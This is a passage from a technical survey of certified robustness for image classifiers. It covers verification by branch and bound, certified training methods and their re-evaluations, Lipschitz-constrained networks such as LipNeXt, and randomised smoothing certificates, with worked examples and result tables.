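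At 8/255, by contrast, the best totals came from losses that understated the estimate. The accuracy of the approximation therefore doesn't explain which objective trains the best network. A more plausible explanation is that the interval term acts as a penalty that makes the network easier to verify, and that its best strength depends on how much computation the verifier can do after training.

### Branch and bound

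The verifiers that make this division of labour possible mostly use branch and bound, which combines quick bounds with splitting into cases:

1. Compute a lower bound on the smallest margin from a relaxation. If it is positive, the input is certified.
2. Run attacks. If one finds a successful change, the input is not robust.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems. In one its input is at least zero, and in the other at most zero. The neuron is linear in each, so it no longer needs a relaxation.
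4. Bound each subproblem, discard those with a positive bound, and keep splitting the rest until none remain, an attack succeeds or time runs out.

The example network needs one split at ε = 0.9, where the true smallest margin is 0.2. The inputs to both hidden units range over [−0.8, 2.8], and the best triangle bound on the margin is −0.02, so the relaxation narrowly fails to prove that the margin is positive. Splitting the second unit gives two cases. If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then h2 = x1 − x2. Since h1 ≥ x1 + x2, the margin is at least 2 + 2x2, which is at least 0.2. If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and the margin is at least 2. Both bounds are positive, which completes the proof.

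The choice of neuron matters because splitting the first one instead leaves a bound of −0.02 in the case x1 + x2 ≥ 0, so the verifier would have to split again. In the worst case, the number of subproblems doubles with every unstable neuron, so training has to keep the number of unstable neurons low.

The constraint that defines a subproblem can also improve its bound. In the case just mentioned, the relaxation gives

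margin ≥ 1.38 + (2/9)x1 + (16/9)x2.

Over the whole box of inputs, this has a minimum of −0.2 at (0.1, −0.9), but that point violates x1 + x2 ≥ 0. Bound propagation methods such as CROWN could not make full use of these constraints, so verifiers commonly passed the subproblems to slow linear-programming solvers. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) brought the constraints into bound propagation with extra parameters β. Here we can subtract β(x1 + x2) from the right-hand side for any β ≥ 0, and the inequality remains valid because the subtracted term is never negative in this case. With β = 2/9, the terms in x1 cancel and the minimum rises to −0.02, which is the best bound the triangle relaxation can give.

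The verifier can adjust the β values by gradient descent and process many subproblems at once on a graphics card. Wang and colleagues report that it runs up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programming. Their method became part of α,β-CROWN, which also optimises the slopes of the lower lines and won the 2021 verification competition.

Reported certified accuracy can depend heavily on this step. De Palma and colleagues verified their MTL-IBP networks with three methods of increasing strength, allowing branch and bound up to 30 minutes per image:

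| Dataset and ε | Intervals | Better of intervals and CROWN | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.0% | 51.4% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.6% | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 0.1% | 23.7% | 26.1% |

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 2/255, the interval bounds used in training certify none of the test images by the end of training, and branch and bound certifies 12 percentage points more of them than the best quick method. At 8/255, the gain is less than one point. With a larger budget, there is more to prove and branch and bound is less effective, so training has to put more weight on the interval bounds.

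Müller and colleagues found the same dependence when they varied λ. As they shrank the box from the full budget, certified accuracy dropped quickly under interval bounds. It dropped more slowly under a linear relaxation but never benefited from the network's higher clean accuracy. It rose at first only with a branch-and-bound verifier, then fell once the box became too small. SABR's advantage over IBP in certified accuracy therefore depends on having a strong verifier and the time to run it.

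### Learning from empirically robust teachers

Two papers from 2026 use knowledge distillation to try to pass on some of the higher clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks. An adversarially trained network serves as the teacher, and a student network learns to imitate its outputs or internal values as well as to predict the labels.

De Palma gives the student the same architecture as the teacher and compares their features, which are the values just before the last layer. The method, CC-Dist, adds a distance term to the CC-IBP loss. Let t_i be the teacher's i-th feature on the clean image, and let a_i be the student's at x_adv. IBP gives a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i on the student's feature over the whole budget. CC-Dist mixes the attacked value with each limit, using the same α as the loss:

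p_i = (1 − α)a_i + α l_i and q_i = (1 − α)a_i + α u_i.

It then penalises

Σ_i max{(p_i − t_i)², (q_i − t_i)²}.

At α = 0, the penalty is the squared distance between the teacher's features and the student's features under attack. At α = 1, it is an upper bound on that distance for every allowed change. The penalty therefore mixes an attack with a bound, like the loss it accompanies.

The table gives mean clean and certified accuracy over six training runs.

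| Dataset and ε | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% / 63.5% | 81.6% / 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% / 34.9% | 55.2% / 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% / 26.5% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.4% / 13.6% | 28.6% / 14.1% |

Clean accuracy rose on every benchmark without loss of certified accuracy. The gains in certified accuracy were modest but larger than the variation between runs, except on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the difference was well within that variation.

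The student is far easier to verify than its teacher. At 2/255, De Palma's verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images for one teacher and 64.4% for its student. The student's clean accuracy was lower, at 81.6% compared with the teacher's 88.2%. A teacher with ordinary training produced worse students, which suggests that the student benefits from the teacher's robust features and not only from its better clean accuracy.

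*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* proposes a simpler objective, AD-CERT, which compares predicted probabilities and keeps the teacher out of the interval bounds:

(1 − α) KL(P_t(x) ‖ P_s(x_adv)) + α × IBP loss.

P_t(x) contains the teacher's class probabilities on the clean image, and P_s(x_adv) contains the student's on the attacked image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Its gradient with respect to the student's logit for class i is the student's probability for that class minus the teacher's. Ordinary adversarial training has the same gradient, except that it uses a label with 100% on the correct class instead of the teacher's probabilities.

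The distillation term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose there are two classes, and the teacher gives the correct one 60% while the student gives it 99% under attack. The student's ordinary loss at that point is 0.01, but the KL term is 1.18, so the objective pulls the student towards the teacher's less confident prediction. AD-CERT is thus further from a true bound than MTL-IBP. In tests with a common setup, its largest gain in certified accuracy over distillation from features was 5.4 percentage points.

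### Two re-evaluations

Progress in this area is hard to judge from the original papers because researchers often copied results for earlier methods from publications that used different verifiers, time limits and training schedules. They also tuned their own methods more carefully than the older ones.

Mao and colleagues built CTBench to repeat the comparison with one seven-layer architecture, one code library and one verifier. They also corrected faults in existing implementations. Some, for example, used different batch normalisation statistics for the attack and the loss. Batch normalisation uses statistics estimated from the training images to rescale each layer, so the attack targeted a slightly different network from the one being trained.

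After retuning, almost every method improved on its published certified accuracy, and the older ones often improved most. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from the published 0.52 points to 0.10 on MNIST at 0.3, and from 0.47 to 0.13 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At the smaller budget of 2/255, it fell only from 10.4 points to 8.4.

CTBench still reports one configuration per method, chosen mainly for certified accuracy. Each method can trade some clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing single configurations may favour one method only because of where its configuration lies on that trade-off. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos therefore compared whole trade-off curves in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. For each method and benchmark, an automatic search trained 300 configurations and kept the Pareto front, the configurations that no other configuration beat on both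 measures. Quick verifiers guided the search, and α,β-CROWN then verified selected configurations from the front.

The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. If Kaulen and colleagues list two configurations for a method, the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| ε | Method | Earlier publications | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
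| 2/255 | IBP | 66.8% / 52.9% | 67.5% / 56.0% | 69.2% / 56.0% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.5% / 54.0% | 67.6% / 57.1% | 76.3% / 60.9% |
| 2/255 | TAPS | 75.1% / 61.6% | 74.4% / 61.3% | – |
| 2/255 | STAPS | 79.8% / 63.0% | 77.1% / 64.2% | – |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.2% / 62.8% | 77.9% / 63.6% | 80.2% / 64.4% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.1% / 63.2% | 78.8% / 64.4% | 79.9% / 64.5% |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.4% | – | – |
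| 8/255 | IBP | 48.9% / 35.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 51.0% / 35.4% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.3% / 33.4% | 48.3% / 32.6% | 52.5% / 34.4% |
| 8/255 | TAPS | 49.8% / 35.1% | 50.0% / 35.3% | – |
| 8/255 | STAPS | 52.8% / 34.7% | 51.5% / 35.1% | – |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.4% / 35.1% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 54.9% / 35.0% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.4% / 35.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 54.2% / 35.3% |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.2% / 35.1% | – | – |

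The older methods had been under-tuned. Kaulen and colleagues report that CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy over the best earlier result at radius 2/255, and its certified accuracy also rose. In the original papers, SABR led CROWN-IBP by 7.7 points of clean accuracy and 8.9 points of certified accuracy. With both methods tuned the same way, the table shows leads of 3.8 and 3.5 points, so perhaps half of the apparent progress came from tuning. Much of CROWN-IBP's improvement came from gradually shifting from clean to certified loss, a step that later work had dropped as unnecessary.

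At small perturbation budgets, SABR tends to give better clean accuracy and MTL-IBP better certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one SABR configuration reached 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy was only 0.4 points below MTL-IBP's best, a gap that could be due to chance because repeated training runs varied by up to about 0.5 points. The difference is clearer on TinyImageNet, where SABR reached 42.1% clean and 27.4% certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached 39.8% and 30.7%.

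Most of these numbers are probably too high as predictions for new images, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test set. Each certificate is still valid for its test image, but tuning on the test set selects settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search using a fifth of the training images for validation. At 2/255, every resulting front was worse than the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost every front was. Holding out those images also leaves fewer to train on, which may explain part of the difference.

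Verification time is another practical constraint. Verifying the SABR configurations at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours and left the front unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues argue that training research should aim for networks that can be verified quickly, instead of relying on ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

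Certified accuracy at 8/255 has barely improved. Shi and colleagues reached 35.0% with pure IBP in 2021, and every result in the table is between 32.6% and 35.4%. The newer methods have mainly improved clean accuracy, and careful tuning of IBP and CROWN-IBP achieves part of the same gain. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may be fundamentally limited at this budget. SortNet, whose architecture limits how much it can amplify ℓ∞ changes, certified 40.4% at 8/255 in 2022, with 54.8% clean accuracy.

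## Networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant

SortNet belongs to a family of classifiers whose design limits how much they can amplify a change in the input. Certifying such a network requires no separate verifier, because one forward pass gives the margin and dividing that margin by a known constant gives a certified radius. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) could certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute. Most of this work concerns ℓ2 changes, so norms and budgets below are ℓ2 unless stated otherwise.

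### The certificate

Suppose the map from the input to the vector of logits has the global Lipschitz constant L. A change δ then moves the logit vector by at most L‖δ‖. If the correct logit changes by a and a rival's by b, the margin changes by a − b, and

|a − b| ≤ √2 √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 L‖δ‖.

The decision cannot change while the right-hand side is smaller than the smallest margin m(x), so the certified radius is

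m(x) / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this result. For ℓ∞ changes, √2 becomes 2.

The radius also follows from Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem. The gradient of a margin is the difference between two rows of the network's Jacobian, so its norm is at most √2L. This bound can replace the local constant in the theorem, and because it holds everywhere, the ball's radius R no longer matters.

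The certified accuracy at budget ε is exactly the share of test inputs with

m(x) > √2 L ε.

When L = 1, the usual budgets of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 require margins of about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, so one pass over the test set gives the certified accuracy at every budget.

These budgets are small. With an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, an adversary can change one colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 36 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values by 0.65 levels each. Certified accuracies at this budget therefore cannot be compared with those at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

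A global Lipschitz constant can in principle give exact certificates, if training can find the right function. With two classes, one such function is a score equal to the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Brau and colleagues explain that its slope is 1 almost everywhere and its absolute value is the exact radius. Hein and Andriushchenko had objected that an ideal robust classifier is flat over large regions and steep between them, which makes its global constant uninformative, but a network can make the same decisions using the distance score instead.

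### Why the layers should be orthogonal

The usual way to bound L is to multiply the norms of the layers. For the ten random matrices in the discussion of Peck and colleagues' bound, this product was about 200 times too large. The error disappears if every matrix W is orthogonal (WᵀW = I). Orthogonal matrices and their products preserve the length of every vector, so the product of the norms and the norm of the product are both 1.

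The first layer of the example network has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), which form √2 times an orthogonal matrix, so the ℓ2 product bound was exact for this network. Dividing all the logits by √2 makes the network 1-Lipschitz and gives a margin of √2 at (1, 0), but the certified radius is still 1. Orthogonality does not help in the same way against ℓ∞ changes, for which the product bound gave only half the exact radius.

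The activation function matters too. ReLU never amplifies a change, but it blocks changes wherever its input is negative. To compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network needs two layers of norm √2 each, so the product is 2 although the slope of |x| never exceeds 1. Designers therefore often use MaxMin, which takes two values and outputs the larger and then the smaller. With MaxMin, two layers of norm 1 can compute |x|. The first layer produces (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a last layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 gives |x|.

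Shortcuts between layers also loosen the bound. If a block computes x + g(x) and g has the Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. With g(x) = −x/2 this gives 1.5, while the true constant is 0.5. Hu and colleagues' LiResNet makes g a single convolution, so the block is linear and its norm is easy to compute directly. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 for networks with different numbers of blocks.

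| Blocks | No shortcuts | Ordinary shortcuts | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |

Only LiResNet improved steadily with depth, though not by much.

### Three ways to impose the constraint

The oldest way is a penalty. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, penalise

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

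using the Frobenius norm. Minimising this fully after every training step would take too long, so they make one small correction instead:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This changes each singular value σ to (1 + β)σ − βσ³. With β = 1/2, a singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. The resulting matrices are only approximately orthogonal, and small errors compound across layers. If 20 layers each have norm 1.05, the product of their norms is about 2.7.

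The second way is a parameterisation. The optimiser adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into a layer that is 1-Lipschitz whatever θ is. Brau and colleagues list many such formulas, including these:

| Method | Layer | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ | orthogonal |
| SOC | W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + …, with the same A | orthogonal if the series is complete |
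| BRO | W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | orthogonal |
| AOL | W = θD^(−1/2), where the diagonal matrix D contains the sums of absolute values in the rows of θᵀθ | norm at most 1 |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b), with the same D | 1-Lipschitz, with a built-in shortcut |

In two dimensions, A has off-diagonal entries a and −a, and the Cayley formula gives a rotation by the angle 2 arctan(a). AOL makes the example network's first layer orthogonal, because D is twice the identity for that layer. For most other matrices, the resulting matrix shrinks vectors in some directions.

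SOC has to cut off its series. In the two-dimensional case with a = 1, stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix of norm 1.12, and the norms of ten such layers multiply to about 3. Real implementations use more terms, but *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that SOC layers can still exceed a Lipschitz constant of 1. The paper's own method, BRO, avoids this problem because its formula involves no iterative approximation.

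Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, since making the small kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. Cayley and BRO layers use a Fourier transform to split a circular convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, then make each matrix orthogonal. Every layer therefore needs a Fourier transform and its inverse.

The third way is to start with orthogonal matrices and choose updates that keep them orthogonal. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the update is

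W ← W exp(−ηA), with A = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2,

where η is the learning rate. Since Aᵀ = −A, the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with W. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, noticed that the exponent is tiny when the learning rate is around 0.001, so a few terms of the series suffice. If the two-dimensional exponent has a = 0.01 instead of 1, stopping after the squared term makes the norm too large by only about one part in a billion. Once per epoch, they also replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors. According to Brau and colleagues, no such update is known for convolution kernels.

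### Losses that enlarge the margin

A small Lipschitz constant does not help if the margins are small too. Tsuzuku and colleagues' training method adds √2Lε to every logit except the correct one before computing the cross-entropy. The loss becomes

log(1 + Σ exp(−(m_k − √2Lε))).

This is the certified loss used with linear relaxations, computed from the lower bound μ_k = m_k − √2Lε. The bound is sound as long as the training method does not underestimate L. The optimiser can reduce the loss by raising the margins or lowering L.

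On an MNIST architecture from Wong and Kolter, this training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. That exceeds the median change of 0.97 that an attack needed to fool the ordinarily trained network, and a stronger attack could only widen the difference. Much of the increase in certified radius came from a tighter bound. The computed Lipschitz constant was about 40 times the largest gradient norm that Tsuzuku and colleagues could find for the ordinary network, and 1.4 times for the new one. Against ℓ∞ changes, the method did worse than Wong and Kolter's. Its median certified radius corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.036, while theirs certified more than 94% of images at 0.1.

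Tsuzuku and colleagues also compared their method with Parseval networks, using a 16-layer network on images of house numbers. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack with a budget of 0.5, their network kept 55.1% accuracy. The Parseval network kept 17.9%, about the same as a network trained with weight decay. On clean images, their network had 96.4% accuracy and the Parseval network 98.3%. They attribute the difference in robustness to their loss, which rewards large margins and includes batch normalisation in L, whereas in the Parseval network batch normalisation could undo the limits on the weights.

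A simpler choice is the hinge loss, max(0, √2Lε − m), which is zero once the input has a certificate at ε. Brau and colleagues also describe an offset cross-entropy with a temperature t,

t log(1 + Σ exp(−(m_k − m₀)/t)),

where the offset m₀ is typically √2Lε. With t = 1 this is Tsuzuku and colleagues' loss, and as t approaches zero it becomes the hinge loss. The temperature controls how long the loss keeps pushing after the margin has passed the offset. With two classes and a margin 0.3 above the offset, the slope of the loss has size 0.43 at t = 1 but only 0.05 at t = 0.1. Higher temperatures therefore favour certificates at large radii, at some cost in clean accuracy.

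With many classes, training can keep widening the margin over the closest rival class, only for another class to become the closest. In the first 100 epochs on TinyImageNet, the closest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images. LiResNet's loss, EMMA, therefore adds a separate offset to each rival's score. The offset is the smaller of the margin needed at ε and the current margin, but never less than zero. Every rival that scores below the correct class, but by less than the needed margin, then has an adjusted score equal to the correct class's, so all of these rivals get equal weight. Compared with an earlier loss, EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy by 1.5 points on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, but by only 0.1 on CIFAR-10, which has 10.

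A Lipschitz network cannot give every image a large margin, because it has limited capacity to fit the data. So Lai and colleagues designed a loss that puts less weight on images whose margins are already large enough, to focus training on the rest.

### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, from January 2026, is the largest network of this kind so far. It has no convolutions, because its optimiser can handle only matrices. Something else must therefore carry information between neighbouring pixels, and Hu and colleagues use shifts. Each block computes

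σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

where X contains the channels at each pixel, p is a learned code for the pixel's position, and R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. S moves a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. No step can increase the distance between two inputs.

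The paper justifies the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. In one dimension, a kernel that preserves lengths must be orthogonal to every shifted copy of itself. If it had more than one non-zero entry, we could shift the copy until only the two outermost non-zero entries overlapped, and the inner product would be the product of those two entries, which is not zero. This argument needs an image about twice as wide as the kernel. On a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves lengths, so the theorem as stated is slightly too general. The certificates do not depend on the theorem, because shifts preserve lengths regardless.

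Here are the results on CIFAR-10. The last three rows add training images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (with BRO layers) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
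| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO layers, generated data | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated data | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, generated data | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Among networks trained without generated data, LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy at the two smaller budgets. AOL has the highest at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is much lower. The larger LipNeXt does better than the smaller one at 36/255 but 2.6 points worse at 108/255. Hu and colleagues report that certified accuracy falls as they scale up further, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

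The generated images made more difference than the architecture. They raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter network by 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points at the three budgets. That network led BRO layers trained on generated data by at most 0.9 points. With generated data, seven older ways of controlling the constant all reached between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255. One of them, Cayley, had reached 61.4% with its original network. Much of the progress since then seems to come from better data, losses and surrounding architecture. More data has diminishing returns, however. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% certified accuracy.

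### Scaling to ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the two budgets. The table gives clean and certified accuracy.

| Network | Generated data | ε = 36/255 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet, 86 million parameters | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet, 86 million parameters | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion parameters | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
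| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The improvement at ε = 1 is large, from 14.2% to 22.4%. At ε = 36/255, the biggest LipNeXt is only half a percentage point ahead of an 86-million-parameter BRONet trained with generated data. LipNeXt might also gain from generated images, but these networks were trained without them.

Work on randomised smoothing, which gives probabilistic certificates, often uses a budget of 1. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, this budget changes each value by about two thirds of a level. The 2-billion-parameter network's answer is guaranteed to be correct under all changes within this budget for fewer than a quarter of the images.

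Hu and colleagues studied scaling by training networks on 400 of the ImageNet classes at ε = 1. With 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. This multiplies the parameters by about 16, so each doubling of the parameters added nearly two points on average, with no sign of levelling off. Clean accuracy rose faster, from 40.5% to 51.7%. Adding layers helped less. At a width of 2,048 channels, certified accuracy was 26.2% with 32 layers, 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128.

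There is some theoretical reason to expect larger networks to do better. Hu and colleagues' 2023 paper cites Bubeck and Sellke's result that fitting data with a smooth function takes about d times as many parameters as fitting it with a non-smooth one, where d is the number of input dimensions. But on the full ImageNet task, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy by only 0.9 points at ε = 36/255 and 1.3 points at ε = 1, so increasing size alone looks like an inefficient way to reach high certified accuracy.

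### Errors in the constant

As with CLEVER, an underestimate of L makes the radii too large. Many implementations estimate a layer's norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early underestimates the norm. Gram iteration, a newer method, avoids this error by approaching the norm from above.

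Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, the training method on which LiResNet builds. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a budget of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

LipNeXt does not need the power method, but it trains in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that the constant then depends on the arithmetic used throughout the pipeline. If each of 32 blocks amplified changes in its input by half a percent, the reported radii would be 17% too large. Computing the singular values of the finished matrices in higher precision would reveal errors in the weights, but not rounding errors in the forward pass.

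### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

Transformers, the architecture behind most large models, are built around self-attention. This operation takes a sequence of vectors, such as patches of an image, and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them, using weights that depend on inner products between the vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant.

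The one-dimensional case shows why. Given numbers x₁, …, x_N, the i-th output is Σ_j P_ij x_j, where the weights P_ij are proportional to exp(a x_i x_j) and add up to 1. If x_i = 0, all the weights are equal and the output is the plain average. Its derivative with respect to x_i is then

a × (the variance of the N numbers) + 1/N.

For the numbers 0, 10 and −10 with a = 1, the derivative at the first number is 67. For 0, 100 and −100 it is 6,667. A slight change to the first number shifts the attention towards one of the other two, and the output changes faster when they are further away.

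*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs, and pixel values are bounded. But the constant depends on the range of the inputs, and a useful certificate needs a small constant.

Kim and colleagues also proposed a version of attention that replaces the inner product with a negative squared distance and uses the same matrix for both vectors being compared. This version has a global Lipschitz constant, but their ℓ2 bound on it grows roughly like √N log N with the sequence length N. For an image cut into 196 patches and a single attention unit of dimension 64, with weight matrices of norm 1, the bound is about 24 for one layer, while an orthogonal layer has a constant of 1. According to *CertViT* (2023), simply forcing the constant down makes transformers hard to train and leaves both clean and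 certified accuracy very low.

Hu and colleagues (2023) tried several Lipschitz versions of attention, and none performed nearly as well as LiResNet. They suspect that the bounds on the attention layers are too loose and that the networks may therefore be more robust than certified. *LipShiFT* (2025) keeps the general layout of a vision transformer but replaces attention with shifts of some channels, much as LipNeXt does. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

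## Randomised smoothing and training for its certificate

Lipschitz networks obtain their certificate by excluding many standard layers, including attention. Randomised smoothing instead builds a certifiable classifier from any network. We add Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classify each copy with the network and take a vote. The resulting smoothed classifier has a certified ℓ2 radius. Radii and budgets below are ℓ2 unless stated otherwise.

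### The theorem

Let f be the network inside, known as the base classifier, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x. Write p_A for the probability of that class and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the smoothed classifier's decision cannot change within the radius

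R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The result still holds if we replace p_A with a lower bound and p_B with an upper bound. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a smaller radius for the same procedure. The new radius is the largest that anyone can prove from the two probabilities alone.

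Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler valid radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This version certifies nothing if p_A is 1/2 or less. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can still give a positive radius in that case. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.15, the radius is 0.23.

The proof looks for the worst possible base classifier. If the adversary moves the input by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. We know only that f assigns class A to a set of points with probability p_A under the old cloud, and we want the smallest probability that such a set can have under the new one. The worst set consists of the points whose density falls most, relative to its old value. At a point z, the ratio of the new density to the old is

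exp(⟨δ, z − x⟩/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst base classifier is therefore linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For this classifier, the move reduces the probability of class A from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) give a shorter proof of the result in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They show that Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The difference between two such scores can therefore change by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, so R is a margin divided by a limit on its slope, as in the previous section. Here the limit depends only on the noise level σ, so it holds for any network weights.

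### A certificate in numbers

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A by sampling because nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then count how often the network predicts that class on 100,000 fresh copies. From this count they compute a lower confidence bound that exceeds the true p_A with probability at most 0.1%.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the class gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes. The confidence bound is 0.897, so the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.897) = 0.63. If we had drawn only 100 copies and counted 90 votes, the bound would be 0.775 and the radius 0.38.

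Even a unanimous vote among 100,000 noisy copies establishes only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the limit is 3.2σ, so getting a larger radius depends much more on adding noise than on adding samples.

### What the guarantee covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may be less robust. With σ = 0.5, the example network assigns class A to 98.55% of noisy copies of the input (1, 0), which gives the smoothed classifier a certified radius of 1.09. The network's own exact radius is 1. At (1, −1.05), the network predicts B, but the smoothed classifier still predicts A. The region where the network predicts B is a wedge with its corner at (1, −1), and the smoothed classifier differs because most noisy copies of a point near that corner fall outside the wedge.

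The guarantee is also probabilistic. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. In a test on 10,000 images, we should therefore expect at most 10 false certificates, which would inflate the certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Hu and colleagues argue that even this failure rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated for typical vote counts. In the example with 90,000 votes, cutting the failure probability to one in a million lowers the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628.

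A more practical gap is that the deployed classifier also votes by sampling, usually with far fewer copies, and abstains if the vote is too close. An adversary inside the certified radius can't change the ideal smoothed classifier's answer, but may be able to force an abstention by bringing the vote close to a tie. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet images when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000.

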